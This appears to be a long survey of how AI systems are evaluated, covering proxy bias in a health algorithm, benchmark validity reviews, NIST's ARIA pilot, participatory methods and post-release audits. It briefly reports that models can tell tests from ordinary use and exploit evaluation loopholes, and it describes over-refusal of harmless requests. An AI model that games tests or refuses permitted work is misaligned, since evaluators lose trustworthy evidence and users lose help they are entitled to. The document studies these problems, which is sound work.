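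Health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because places are expensive, health systems use software to find the patients who will benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers obtained the scores, medical records and insurance records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

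The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that patients whose care costs the most need the most care. It did not use race.

| Patients with the same risk score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the cutoff for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |

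With R for the risk score, C for cost and H for the amount of illness, the pattern is

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White]

E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]

An auditor who checked the predictions against cost would have found little difference between Black and white patients. Checking them against illness would have revealed that Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. This was because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients, on average $1,801 less a year than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. An accurate prediction of cost therefore had to understate Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for the lower spending, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

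The Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, so competition on that metric would not have exposed the problem.

To see how much the choice of outcome mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues used the same method to train new models on the hospital's own data, each predicting a different outcome. Of the 3% of patients ranked highest by the model that predicted total cost, 14.1% were Black. For the model that predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up, 26.7% were. That model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on cost.

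The study's best-known result, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill. The rise shows how large the gap in health was, but none of the models they trained produced it.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection within the same risk-score bands would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients predicted to be sickest in each band would have given 26.9%.

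This strongly supports the view that careless measurement was at fault. The researchers kept the same patients and training method but changed the outcome the model was trained to predict, which nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. They also used numbers to find the problem. Still, a count of chronic conditions is another proxy, and it probably misses illness in people who rarely see a doctor. The experiments also show only whom each model would select, not whether those patients would have become healthier.

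### From a vague idea to a score

The health-care developers moved from "need" to "cost" in one step. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) recommends separating four levels, adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The paper's example is text that demeans social groups. The table applies the same levels to harmful advice from an imaginary health chatbot.

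| Level | What it contains | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the term | Dangerous doses, crash diets, false reassurance, needless alarm |
| Systematised concept | An explicit definition, tied to things people can observe | Advice to delay emergency care, exceed a drug's maximum dose or stop a prescribed drug without asking a doctor |
| Measurement instrument | The procedure that produces the numbers | Two nurses read each conversation and mark these three kinds of advice, and a doctor settles disagreements |
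| Measurements | The resulting numbers | 30 of 1,000 conversations contain harmful advice |

Once an evaluator has written down the definition and the procedure, people can argue about each separately. A patients' group might object that the definition leaves out advice that frightens healthy people into needless tests. A pharmacist might accept the definition but find that the nurses missed half the overdoses. Better training for the nurses would address the pharmacist's complaint but not the patients' objection.

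The definition also has to specify how to combine the three kinds of advice. Counting every conversation that contains any of them gives a slightly high dose of a mild painkiller the same weight as advice to ignore a stroke. The 3% figure also depends on which conversations the nurses read. If all 1,000 came from people asking about colds, the figure would reveal little about what the chatbot tells people with chest pain.

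Wallach and colleagues say that machine learning researchers often jump from the background concept straight to an instrument. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular benchmarks for stereotyping. The benchmarks' creators defined a stereotype only loosely, so the online workers who helped build them had to use their own ideas. One worker might count a true generalisation about a group as a stereotype and another might not, and nobody can tell from the score which idea of a stereotype it reflects.

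### What 445 benchmarks define and defend

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the review that Branford and Kraft cite, examined how often the makers of language-model benchmarks leave such gaps. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and searched the titles and abstracts for language-model benchmarks, which left 2,189. A language model then screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts selected 445 of these and answered a set of questions about each.

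About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were for terms with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". If the papers with no definition are included, roughly 59% of the benchmarks lacked an agreed definition of what they measured. About 47% of the papers offered no argument or evidence that their benchmark was valid. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

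More than a third of the benchmarks took material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. This can narrow a test in ways that are easy to miss. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A benchmark built from those problems therefore doesn't test arithmetic with awkward numbers.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for benchmark makers:

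1. Define what the benchmark measures, including what it leaves out.
2. Keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole task.
4. Explain the limits of any reused material.
5. Check whether models have already seen the questions, and hold some back.
6. Report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the mistakes that models make.
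8. Argue for the benchmark's validity, with reference to real uses.

They apply it to GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. They judge it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, although models have probably seen some of the questions. They consider the scores weaker evidence of "logical reasoning", because a model also needs to read the question and do the arithmetic. A benchmark's validity therefore depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from it.

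The survey's percentages are approximate. Two experts independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The survey also left out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference. It recorded only whether a paper contained an argument for its benchmark's validity, not whether the benchmark was valid.

### Do benchmarks agree with their labels?

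Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks with usable rankings. They then applied two tests from psychology: benchmarks for the same concept should rank models similarly, and benchmarks for different concepts should rank them less similarly.

Many safety benchmarks failed the first test. Two benchmarks of bias, or two of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, often ranked models quite differently, sometimes in nearly unrelated orders. A buyer who sees a good score on one bias benchmark therefore can't assume that the model would do well on another. Both benchmarks may still be well made, since "bias" may cover several things that aren't correlated.

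Benchmarks of ability had the opposite problem. A knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark ranked models about as similarly as two knowledge benchmarks or two reasoning benchmarks did. This helps anyone who wants a single ranking of models, but makes it hard to say that a model is good at reasoning in particular.

Some benchmarks seem to be mislabeled. BBQ tests for bias with questions like this one: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so which of them is strong? "Not answerable" is one of the options. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may reason badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, and Desai and colleagues report that companies often publish no other bias score when they release a model.

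Another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, has models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and checks the answers for demographic parity. A model that has learned about real income gaps may reproduce them in its answers and score worse on fairness. Whether that counts as bias depends on how someone plans to use the predictions, which the benchmark does not specify.

Benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal also tended to rank models alike when they used a language model as the judge. With this taken into account, benchmarks of the same concept ranked models no more similarly than benchmarks of different concepts. This suggests that the rankings depended more on how the benchmarks were scored than on what they were meant to measure.

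The method can also support a benchmark. Researchers created over-refusal tests to catch models that refuse harmless requests, a fault that refusal tests reward or ignore. As expected, models that did better on one kind of test tended to do worse on the other. However, a model's general ability may affect nearly every score, and Desai and colleagues did not control for it.

### ImpactBench and simulated users

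Broader and better measurement might let researchers score a system's effects on people directly. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), based mainly at the MIT Media Lab, attempt this in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which assembles 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. Each metric describes a behaviour that an observer could spot in a conversation, labelled as good or bad for the user. For example, helping a student to reason towards an answer is labelled good, while doing the task for them is labelled bad.

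The team ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, an average of six for each metric and model, and used a language model to judge whether the behaviour being tested occurred. The models showed the good behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations but avoided the bad ones in only 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skills, where they avoided the bad behaviours in just 16.3% of evaluations. The models differed by 15.9 percentage points in how often they were helpful and by 38.6 points in how often they avoided harm, so a single average would have hidden most of the differences between them.

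Human experts reviewed some of the judge's decisions, and the majority of experts agreed with it in 83.3% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, was 0.667:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.667

This is respectable, but the judge and the experts still disagreed about one case in six. Random disagreements matter little in an average over thousands of conversations, but if the judge rates a certain style of answer more highly, the disagreements could favour some models over others. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine this concern about language-model judges in general.

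ImpactBench addresses several of the critics' complaints. It measures how a model treats people as well as whether the model gets tasks right, it lets outside experts propose metrics, and anyone can trace a score back to the conversations behind it. ImpactBench also found that the ranking of models changed with the age of the simulated user and with the weight given to each metric, so a parent choosing a homework helper and an employer choosing an office assistant could reasonably pick different models.

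However, ImpactBench's simulated students cannot learn, so the benchmark records only what a model does in a conversation. The claim that this behavior helps or harms people rests on earlier studies of real users, which may not apply to a different model, a longer period or a classroom where a teacher steps in. A real teenager might also get bored with a chatbot that keeps asking questions and switch to one that writes the essay. Only field tests can establish predictive validity, by showing that people who use high-scoring models do better than people who use low-scoring ones. Until they do, ImpactBench is better evidence of how models behave than of how they affect people.

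### A valid measure of the wrong thing

Critics object that a carefully validated number could still measure something nobody should act on. Suppose a county had a perfect measure of how likely a defendant is to miss court. It might still be wrong to jail people who lack the bus fare, and no improvement in the measure would reveal that. Branford and Kraft also observe that companies still use benchmarks heavily to promote language models, despite years of criticism, and conclude that something other than good measurement must explain the scores' authority. If so, better measurement may do little to change how companies use the scores.

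Those who favour validation have two replies. Jacobs and Wallach count a measure's consequences as part of its validity, and say that nobody should use a measure if doing so would compromise values they want to uphold. On their account, the county's perfect measure would fail if using it put poor people in jail for being poor. Wallach and colleagues add that outsiders can challenge a definition when it is explicit. For example, a patients' group can dispute a sentence defining harmful advice much more easily than a scoring program.

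Even some critics of benchmark scores still use numbers. Johnson, for example, built a benchmark that compares a language model's answers with those of people in the World Values Survey. On a question about having homosexual neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. The benchmark doesn't measure which country is right, but people can use its figures when they argue about that.

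The health-care case partly supports both sides. Obermeyer and colleagues grant that predicting cost was partly reasonable because the programme existed in part to save money. If that was the aim, the algorithm was a fairly good measure, and anyone who objects to the result has to object to the aim. It was a bad measure if the programme was meant to help the sickest patients. Requiring hospitals to state their aim would have forced them to defend it.

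But the industry openly used cost as its standard approach, and outsiders could show whom it harmed only after they got hold of a hospital's records. Wallach and colleagues recommend consulting affected people when the stakes are high, but evaluators can use their framework without doing so. A company could therefore define its concept clearly and measure it well while ignoring everyone who objects.

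## The case for field tests, qualitative study and public participation

The developer of a health chatbot can define harmful advice precisely and count it reliably without knowing what patients do after reading it. Advocates of field tests want evaluators to find out by watching people use the system. Advocates of public participation want those people to help decide what the evaluators look for. Most of these advocates would keep benchmarks for comparing models, but they think a hospital or school needs other evidence before it adopts a model.

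A US government agency has run a small field test and published scores from it, but the more ambitious proposals of 2026 are still plans with hypothetical examples.

### How close a test comes to what people need

*Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) builds on an argument Mark Ackerman made in 2000 about software for group work. Ackerman held that a gap will always remain between what people need from a technology and what it can do, because human activity is flexible and depends on context, while software is rigid. Liao and Xiao want evaluations to show how wide this gap is for a particular use. They judge an evaluation method by how closely the test resembles the situation in which people will use the system and by how well it measures what those people want from it.

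Their example is a language model that summarises old emails and chats to help someone write the next message. This person might want a summary that covers the important points, is easy to understand and helps them act. If a long thread about moving a meeting ends with a request for an answer by noon, the summary "The team discussed moving Thursday's meeting" might closely match a benchmark's reference answer. But it omits the request, so a reader who relied on it could miss the deadline.

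| Method | How it could test the summaries | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | Compare them with reference summaries, for example of news articles | Low on both scales |
| Benchmark tied to a use | Test on workplace messages and score several qualities | Potentially better on both |
| Human ratings | Ask people whether each summary is fluent and consistent | Better on what people want, but the raters have no message to write |
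| Simulated users | Have software play a reader who must reply | In between, if data from real users support the simulation |
| Study with real users | Give the summaries to people who need to reply | High on both, and highest in the users' own workplace |

More realistic tests tend to cost more. Liao and Xiao think a cheap test is acceptable for an early academic paper on a new algorithm, but would call it irresponsible for an organisation to release a model widely after only cheap tests. They suggest that researchers first study real users to learn what matters to them, then build cheaper ratings and metrics that they can check against the field data. If this worked, one expensive study could improve hundreds of later tests and would supply the evidence about real users that ImpactBench lacks. They leave open how to weigh cost against realism, and acknowledge that a realistic study in one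 workplace may not apply to another.

### From the model to society

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, classify evaluations by what evaluators examine. The team, from Google DeepMind, describes three layers and uses misinformation as the example:

- **Capability:** the model and its parts, including its training data and filters. How often does it state something false?
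- **Human interaction:** people using the system. Do they believe the false statements, and does a label on AI-written text help them?
- **Systemic impact:** institutions and society. Does the public lose trust in shared news sources?

A model can do well at the capability layer and badly at the human interaction layer. Suppose one model makes 50 false statements in 1,000 answers, but its users are wary and catch 90% of them, so they believe five. A second, more accurate model makes only 10, but its users trust it and catch 20%, so they believe eight and are misled more often. At the systemic layer, the damage also depends on whether the country has fact-checkers and institutions that people turn to for reliable information.

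Weidinger and colleagues borrow this approach from safety engineering. Engineers used to assess each component of a system separately and treat the combined results as an assessment of the whole. That worked for hazardous materials in a controlled process, but it misses failures that arise when people and software interact freely. The layers also affect one another. For example, the opinions of the people who label training data can end up in the model's answers.

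In *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) separate what evaluators can test in a model with no set purpose, such as stereotypes, privacy and carbon emissions, from what they can study only in society, such as inequality and the concentration of authority. They worked out the categories in workshops with thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government. They also warn that no evaluation can justify a use that violates people's rights. A field test can therefore have the same weakness as a well-validated score, because a system could work as intended in an institution that should not be using it.

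### What the ARIA pilot found

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, has tried out part of this programme in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) pilot. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing. Model testing checks what an application can do, red teaming has people try to make it fail, and field testing investigates how people engage with it in regular use. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, 2025).

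Each application performed one or more of three tasks, which stood in for more serious risks. Discussing a television series without giving away the plot stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. Meal planning stood in for the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and trip planning stood in for the risk of AI confidently stating falsehoods.

For model testing, NIST gave the meal planner eight fixed prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including versions for a vegetarian and for someone with a nut allergy. Field testers instead planned a meal around their own diets and preferences, and exchanged as many messages with the application as they liked. They then filled in a questionnaire, which included a question about how likely they were to cook the meal. Across the whole pilot, seven annotators labelled 508 conversations.

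NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk.

| Application | Preset prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because each did a different task. Comparing different types of test on the same application is more informative. The television guide and the trip planner both looked riskier when people used them than when NIST ran its preset prompts, so a fixed test alone would have made them look safer. The meal planner looked much less risky in the field, which shows that realistic tests don't always expose hidden dangers and that a fixed test is sometimes harder than ordinary use.

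Field testers and annotators also disagreed. The television guide's risk score was 5.00 based on field testers' answers and 3.58 based on the judgments of annotators who read the conversations. For the trip planner, the scores were 1.67 from field testers and 3.06 from annotators. One possible reason is that people planning a trip can't always tell when an application has invented a landmark. If so, asking users whether they were satisfied would miss some of the errors that matter most.

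These results are weak evidence about any particular application. NIST used only three to eight preset prompts for each task, so different prompts might have changed that column considerably. Testers also followed instructions that began "Suppose you want", so the pilot was closer to a controlled study than to observation of ordinary life. It also has not shown that an application that keeps plot twists secret would protect medical records. Annotators had trouble applying even the rule about spoilers and other forbidden content, and in one set of ratings they recorded 185 violations and 111 cases in which they could not tell.

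The overall scores depend on the formula chosen to combine the results. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, called a measurement tree. Individual ratings sit at the bottom, and a formula summarises them at each level up to a single number at the top. With two pairs of ratings, (1, 3) and (2, 2), averaging at each level gives 2, but taking the highest number at each level gives 3. In all three of NIST's examples, the overall score equals the highest of the three test scores. The meal planner's 6.30 therefore comes entirely from the eight preset prompts, and the field test has no effect on it.

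Measurement trees also make some comparisons impossible. If two systems' trees have the same structure and formulas, and Fₖ is the score at point k, then system 1 counts as no riskier than system 2 only if

Fₖ(system 1) ≤ Fₖ(system 2) for every k

Suppose one meal planner scores 2 on preset prompts and 5 in field tests, while another scores 4 and 3, and lower scores are better. Neither planner is better on both tests, so a leaderboard could not rank them. This is inconvenient for anyone who wants a quick answer, but a hospital that cares mainly about behaviour in use has a good reason to prefer the second planner, and an average would hide it. Greenberg and colleagues say that for now the trees are better for describing systems than for comparing them, because the trees lack advanced methods for measuring uncertainty.

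NIST continued this work in September 2026 with a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also from NIST, offers a draft method for designing a custom assessment. Neither ARIA nor the new framework determines whether anyone may use a system. ARIA is not a certification programme, as GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* points out.

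### CIRCLE in a school

Organisations that want to use AI often start from existing scores. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) recommends starting instead with the concerns of the people the system will affect. Its method has six stages: contextualize, identify, represent, compare, learn and extend. The paper's example is a hypothetical school system considering a chatbot for teachers and students.

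1. **Contextualize.** Evaluators ask school leaders, teachers and the community what they hope for and fear. People worry that teachers and students will hand their own judgement over to the chatbot. The evaluators name this concern "over-reliance" and write a short document, the context brief, that defines it.
2. **Identify.** They decide what over-reliance would look like, such as teachers reviewing less of what the chatbot writes, and choose methods that could detect it.
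3. **Represent.** Teachers from different schools, with different levels of seniority and experience of AI, try out the chatbot. Automated tests run alongside. Evaluators can also recruit people who don't use AI, since the chatbot may affect them too.
4. **Compare.** Evaluators record how often teachers check AI-written quizzes against the required learning outcomes. They set this beside the students' results and the chatbot transcripts.
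5. **Learn.** They discuss the findings with the school in plain language and work out what the findings mean for teaching.
6. **Extend.** After adoption, they monitor the district, its schools, classrooms and individuals, and use what they learn to revise the original questions.

The school could use a benchmark to measure how often the chatbot writes a good quiz. Suppose 95 of every 100 quizzes are fine and five leave out a required topic. A teacher who reads every quiz will probably fix the five, but one who has stopped reading will hand them to students. The benchmark score is the same in both classrooms, so the school can only find out how many teachers have stopped reading by running the trial.

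The trial's own measure is also hard to interpret. A teacher who checks fewer quizzes may be relying too much on the chatbot, or may have learned from experience that its quizzes on fractions are reliable. Evaluators can tell which only if they also examine the quality of the unchecked quizzes and what students learn. CIRCLE allows for this, but Schwartz and colleagues describe no actual trial, so nobody yet knows how well it would work in a busy school.

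CIRCLE's proponents accept that it is slower and more expensive than running a benchmark. Evaluators have to recruit participants, obtain their consent, train them and analyse what they do, and many organisations could not manage this alone. By the time the evaluators report, the supplier may have replaced the model. This is a serious objection for findings about the model's errors but a weaker one for findings about people, because a teacher who stopped reading quizzes in the autumn will probably not start again when a new version arrives in the spring. A school could sensibly repeat the cheap automated tests with every update and save the classroom trial for larger changes.

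### Context specification and FRAME

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) develops CIRCLE's opening stage in more detail. Its example, also hypothetical, is a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants software to rank applicants for the job of operations controller, with a chatbot that answers questions about each candidate. Staff are short of time and tend to trust the candidates at the top of a list.

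The evaluators turn these circumstances into possible chains of cause and effect, which Holmes and colleagues call linking mechanisms. In one, time pressure leads staff to accept the ranking without checking it. In another, a recruiter reads the chatbot's summary before the application, which affects how they judge everything that follows. The ranking may also leave out skill at handling disruption, which is very important in a controller. The operator then knows what evidence to collect, including how often staff overrule the ranking, in which direction, and whether they read the summary first. Testing the ranking software alone could not provide this evidence. As in the reverse-order check that Selbst and colleagues recommend, the evaluators decide what matters before anyone picks a metric, and the process can end in a decision not to use the tool.

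Rail operators and schools could each end up with different definitions, which would make their results hard to compare. The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), a group based at Virginia State University, wants to solve this with shared facilities. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe a "testing sandbox" in which thousands of remote participants would do realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report when they used an answer, worked around it or gave up. Automated scripts would run the same tasks, and comparing their results with the participants' would show how much the outcome depends on the user. A "metrics hub" would turn the results into indicators, such as how often people have to redo work.

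Sharing the cost is a good answer to the complaint that few organisations can afford field tests. But a remote volunteer pretending to route freight has no angry customers or supervisor, so a sandbox lacks some of the realism that justified the expense. FRAME would also have to recruit experts for the panels where tasks need expertise.

Reva Schwartz co-wrote ARIA's pilot plan and the later papers on CIRCLE, context specification and FRAME. The four are best read as stages of one line of thought, so their agreement adds little independent support. Only ARIA has produced scores, and the other three remain frameworks. No organisation seems to have adopted or rejected a system because of any of them so far.

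### Interviews and observation

Even a well-designed trial measures only what its designers thought to measure. Qualitative researchers use interviews and observation partly to find problems that nobody has defined yet. Akrich's fieldwork on solar lighting kits, for example, revealed a problem with replacement tubes that no laboratory test of the lamp would have found. Asking people what they need can also show that benchmarks cover the wrong tasks, as in the medical study that Eriksson and colleagues describe.

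Schwartz and Waters describe a recent example from a workplace that used generative AI. Researchers who observed the employees found them doing several AI-assisted tasks at once and taking on work outside their usual jobs, and their days had become more intense and fragmented. Managers who looked only at the models' capabilities might have expected employees to save time. A benchmark might correctly show that AI can draft a report faster than a person, but it can't record that the employee then had three more reports to write. One workplace can't show how common this is, and observation alone can't establish how much of the change the AI caused. Larger trials with comparison groups can better answer both questions, but researchers first need a reason, such as these observations, to measure the intensity of work as well as its speed.

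### When affected people help to write the test

Participatory evaluation goes further than interviews by letting affected people help decide what evaluators test and what counts as a good result. In the invented example of a housing department whose model sorts repair requests, tenants could write the test messages themselves, in the languages and phrases they use at home. They could also challenge the clerks' old labels, such as those for black mould, and the model might then score much lower than the seller's 94%.

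Public participation is most appealing where people disagree about the right answer. Solaiman and colleagues argue that nobody can measure cultural values neutrally, because every measurement imposes a frame of reference. They report that more evaluators now develop tests with people from a particular culture instead of applying a ready-made list of values.

Some researchers call for "thick" evaluation of how AI represents cultures. The term comes from anthropology, where a thick description includes what an action means to the people involved. Suppose someone asks an image generator for a wedding in Lahore. A thin evaluation might check whether the clothes come from the right region. In a thick evaluation, people from Lahore would discuss the picture. They might say that every detail is correct but the picture looks like a tourist brochure, or that it shows only how rich families marry.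 The evaluators would record these reasons and perhaps build new rating categories from them.

The result is usually an explanation, which a developer can use to improve the model but can't easily put on a leaderboard. A second group from Lahore might also disagree with the first, especially if its members differ in age, class or religion. An evaluator should report that disagreement, since a single "community view" would hide it, just as an average hides errors. Solaiman and colleagues also warn that participants who review hateful material may suffer serious psychological harm.

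### Consultation without power

Organisations can consult people and then ignore them. The rail example shows how easily this could happen, even with good intentions. Holmes and colleagues say that the people who stand to gain or lose from the evaluation should inform it, and they include job candidates among those the software affects. But in their worked example, the evaluators interview staff, managers and senior leaders, and the sample brief lists only people on the employer's side. A candidate might have asked whether the software penalises career breaks, but the brief does not include that question.

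They also suggest that a language model could be a "lightweight" way to gather views when people are hard to reach directly. They accept that evaluators usually have to talk to people to learn about informal workarounds and time pressure. The greater danger is that an organisation under pressure will treat a model's guess about what candidates want as if candidates had said it, even though a model can't withdraw its cooperation or complain to a newspaper as candidates can.

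Real consultation can fail too. Amsterdam, for example, piloted a welfare-fraud model over the objections of a council that represented benefit recipients. As a safeguard, an organisation could say beforehand which findings would make it change or abandon the system. Participants would then know whether they were helping to make a decision or only commenting on one. Few organisations buying these systems will do this voluntarily, so advocates of participation often seek legal requirements.

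### Model cards, impact assessments and the EU's AI Act

The simplest institutional remedy is documentation. A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its intended uses, limits and test results, ideally with separate results for different groups of people. It takes little effort to write and can discourage buyers from using the model in ways the developer never tested. But it does not require anyone to run new tests, and the developer decides what to include.

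In an algorithmic impact assessment, an organisation that plans to use a system records whom the system might affect, what could go wrong and what safeguards apply, preferably before signing a contract. The AI Now Institute, a research group, published a framework for public agencies in 2018, and Canada's government has built an assessment tool. Solaiman and colleagues count both among more than 1,000 AI policy initiatives worldwide.

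The European Union's AI Act requires some of this by law. Developers of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and public benefits, must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. The Act sets no single threshold, so the choice of metric still matters. Public bodies and some private organisations must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. The assessment must cover who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer and how people will oversee the system. The Act's original timetable applied both duties from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them by up to 16 months for uses such as hiring.

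The two duties complement each other. An employer that bought software with an honestly stated accuracy of 90% would still have to consider what happens to the applicants the software wrongly rejects. But a legal duty to write an assessment does not guarantee a good one. Holmes and colleagues cite evidence that organisations often lack the expertise to do these assessments well, and that their internal documents are frequently incomplete or out of date. If the regulator does not check closely, an official may be able to meet the requirement by copying last year's form, without learning anything about the system.

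### Audits after release

An audit checks such promises against what a system does. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that audits should continue after release, partly because developers can engineer a system to do well on a known test. One of its examples is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test ran. A hidden or continuing audit is harder to prepare for.

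What auditors can find depends on their access. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, needed a hospital's records for their study. A company's own staff can usually inspect the model and its training data, but they work for the company. Outside researchers and users are more independent, though they can often see only the model's inputs and outputs. Regulators and trusted third parties may fall in between.

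Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating an audit as a statistical problem, in which the auditor estimates the risk that a system is breaking an agreed limit. Suppose a school district allows harmful advice in at most 2% of a chatbot's conversations. An auditor reads 500 randomly chosen conversations and finds harmful advice in 15 of them, or 3%. The 95% margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the true rate could still be below the limit. If the auditor found the same rate in 5,000 conversations, the margin would be about half a point, and the district could be fairly confident that the chatbot had exceeded the limit. The calculation works only after people have agreed on what counts as harmful, and the dispute over COMPAS shows how hard it can be to agree.

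Finding a problem is also easier than tracing its cause. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical employee who types "I'm feeling overwhelmed" into a company's mental health chatbot. One component retrieves recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a response based on that classification. The passing complaint ends in a formal report. An audit of the language model alone would find nothing wrong, because the model responded sensibly to its input. An audit of the whole product would catch the bad result but might not show which company should fix it.

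Both papers propose methods and do not report completed audits. But audits have a better record than the newer frameworks. After *Gender Shades*, Microsoft and IBM released new versions of their software with lower error rates for darker-skinned women. That audit was relatively cheap, needed no access to the companies' code and gave them a number to improve. It measured accuracy on photographs, so one of the clearest cases of an evaluation changing a product came from a disaggregated benchmark. The audit did not settle whether anyone should use software to guess people's gender.

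### When operational records pass for evaluation

Companies already collect large amounts of data about systems in use, but these records can mislead when treated as a field test. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) show this in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, using self-driving cars. California required companies that tested such cars on its public roads to report disengagements, which happen when a human driver takes over or the car hands back control. People then used the figures to compare companies, although the state's motor vehicle department did not intend them for that purpose. A cautious company that tells its drivers to take over early will report more disengagements than a reckless one.

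Some federal crash reports are also incomplete or duplicated, and the totals don't account for how far each company's cars have driven. Suppose company A reports 10 crashes in 1 million miles and company B reports 30 in 6 million. B has three times as many crashes but half the crash rate. Even the rates would not show which company's cars drive more safely if A operates in a crowded city centre and B on quiet suburban roads.

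Lin and colleagues prefer studies that match mileage and driving conditions, such as an analysis of 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human at the wheel. But rare events need far more data than that. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. If a self-driving fleet were equally dangerous, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be

P(no deaths) = e^(−n/100,000,000)

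If a fleet were only as safe as human drivers, its chance of having no deaths would fall to 5% at about 300 million miles. A fleet would therefore have to drive that far without a death before anyone could be reasonably confident that it was safer than human drivers. The Waymo study covered less than 3% of that distance, so it can provide useful evidence about common crashes but very little about fatal ones.

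Lin and colleagues want people to write an "evaluation contract" before using such records to compare systems. It would specify the ability being evaluated, the event counted, the opportunities for that event, the conditions of use, how the data were produced, and the challenges the system faces. Specifying these things would also help the school evaluate its chatbot. If complaints fell by half in the second term, the chatbot might have improved, but students might also have used it half as often or given up on complaining. The school could check its logs for a drop in use, but it would have to ask students whether they had given up.

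## Do benchmark scores predict what happens when people use a system?

A school or hospital that looks up a model's score wants to know how its own students or patients will fare. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call the difference between a model's results in testing and in the world an "evaluation gap". They also report that pre-release testing has become less reliable, because more models can tell a test from ordinary use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

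All four views accept that there is a gap between benchmark scores and results in use, but they disagree about what it looks like. Defenders of shared benchmarks expect the model with the higher score to work better in use, even if people get less out of it than the score suggests. Critics of abstraction expect scores to fail to predict results wherever those results depend on what people do with the output. Researchers who borrow from psychological testing expect a score to predict only what somebody has shown it to predict. Advocates of field tests expect real use to produce surprises that no fixed test would reveal.

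Some of this disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that scores rank systems correctly, that they predict how much a system will help, and that they predict whom it will help. A score could rank systems well and still be useless for predicting how much they will help or whom.

### The Oxford trial of medical chatbots

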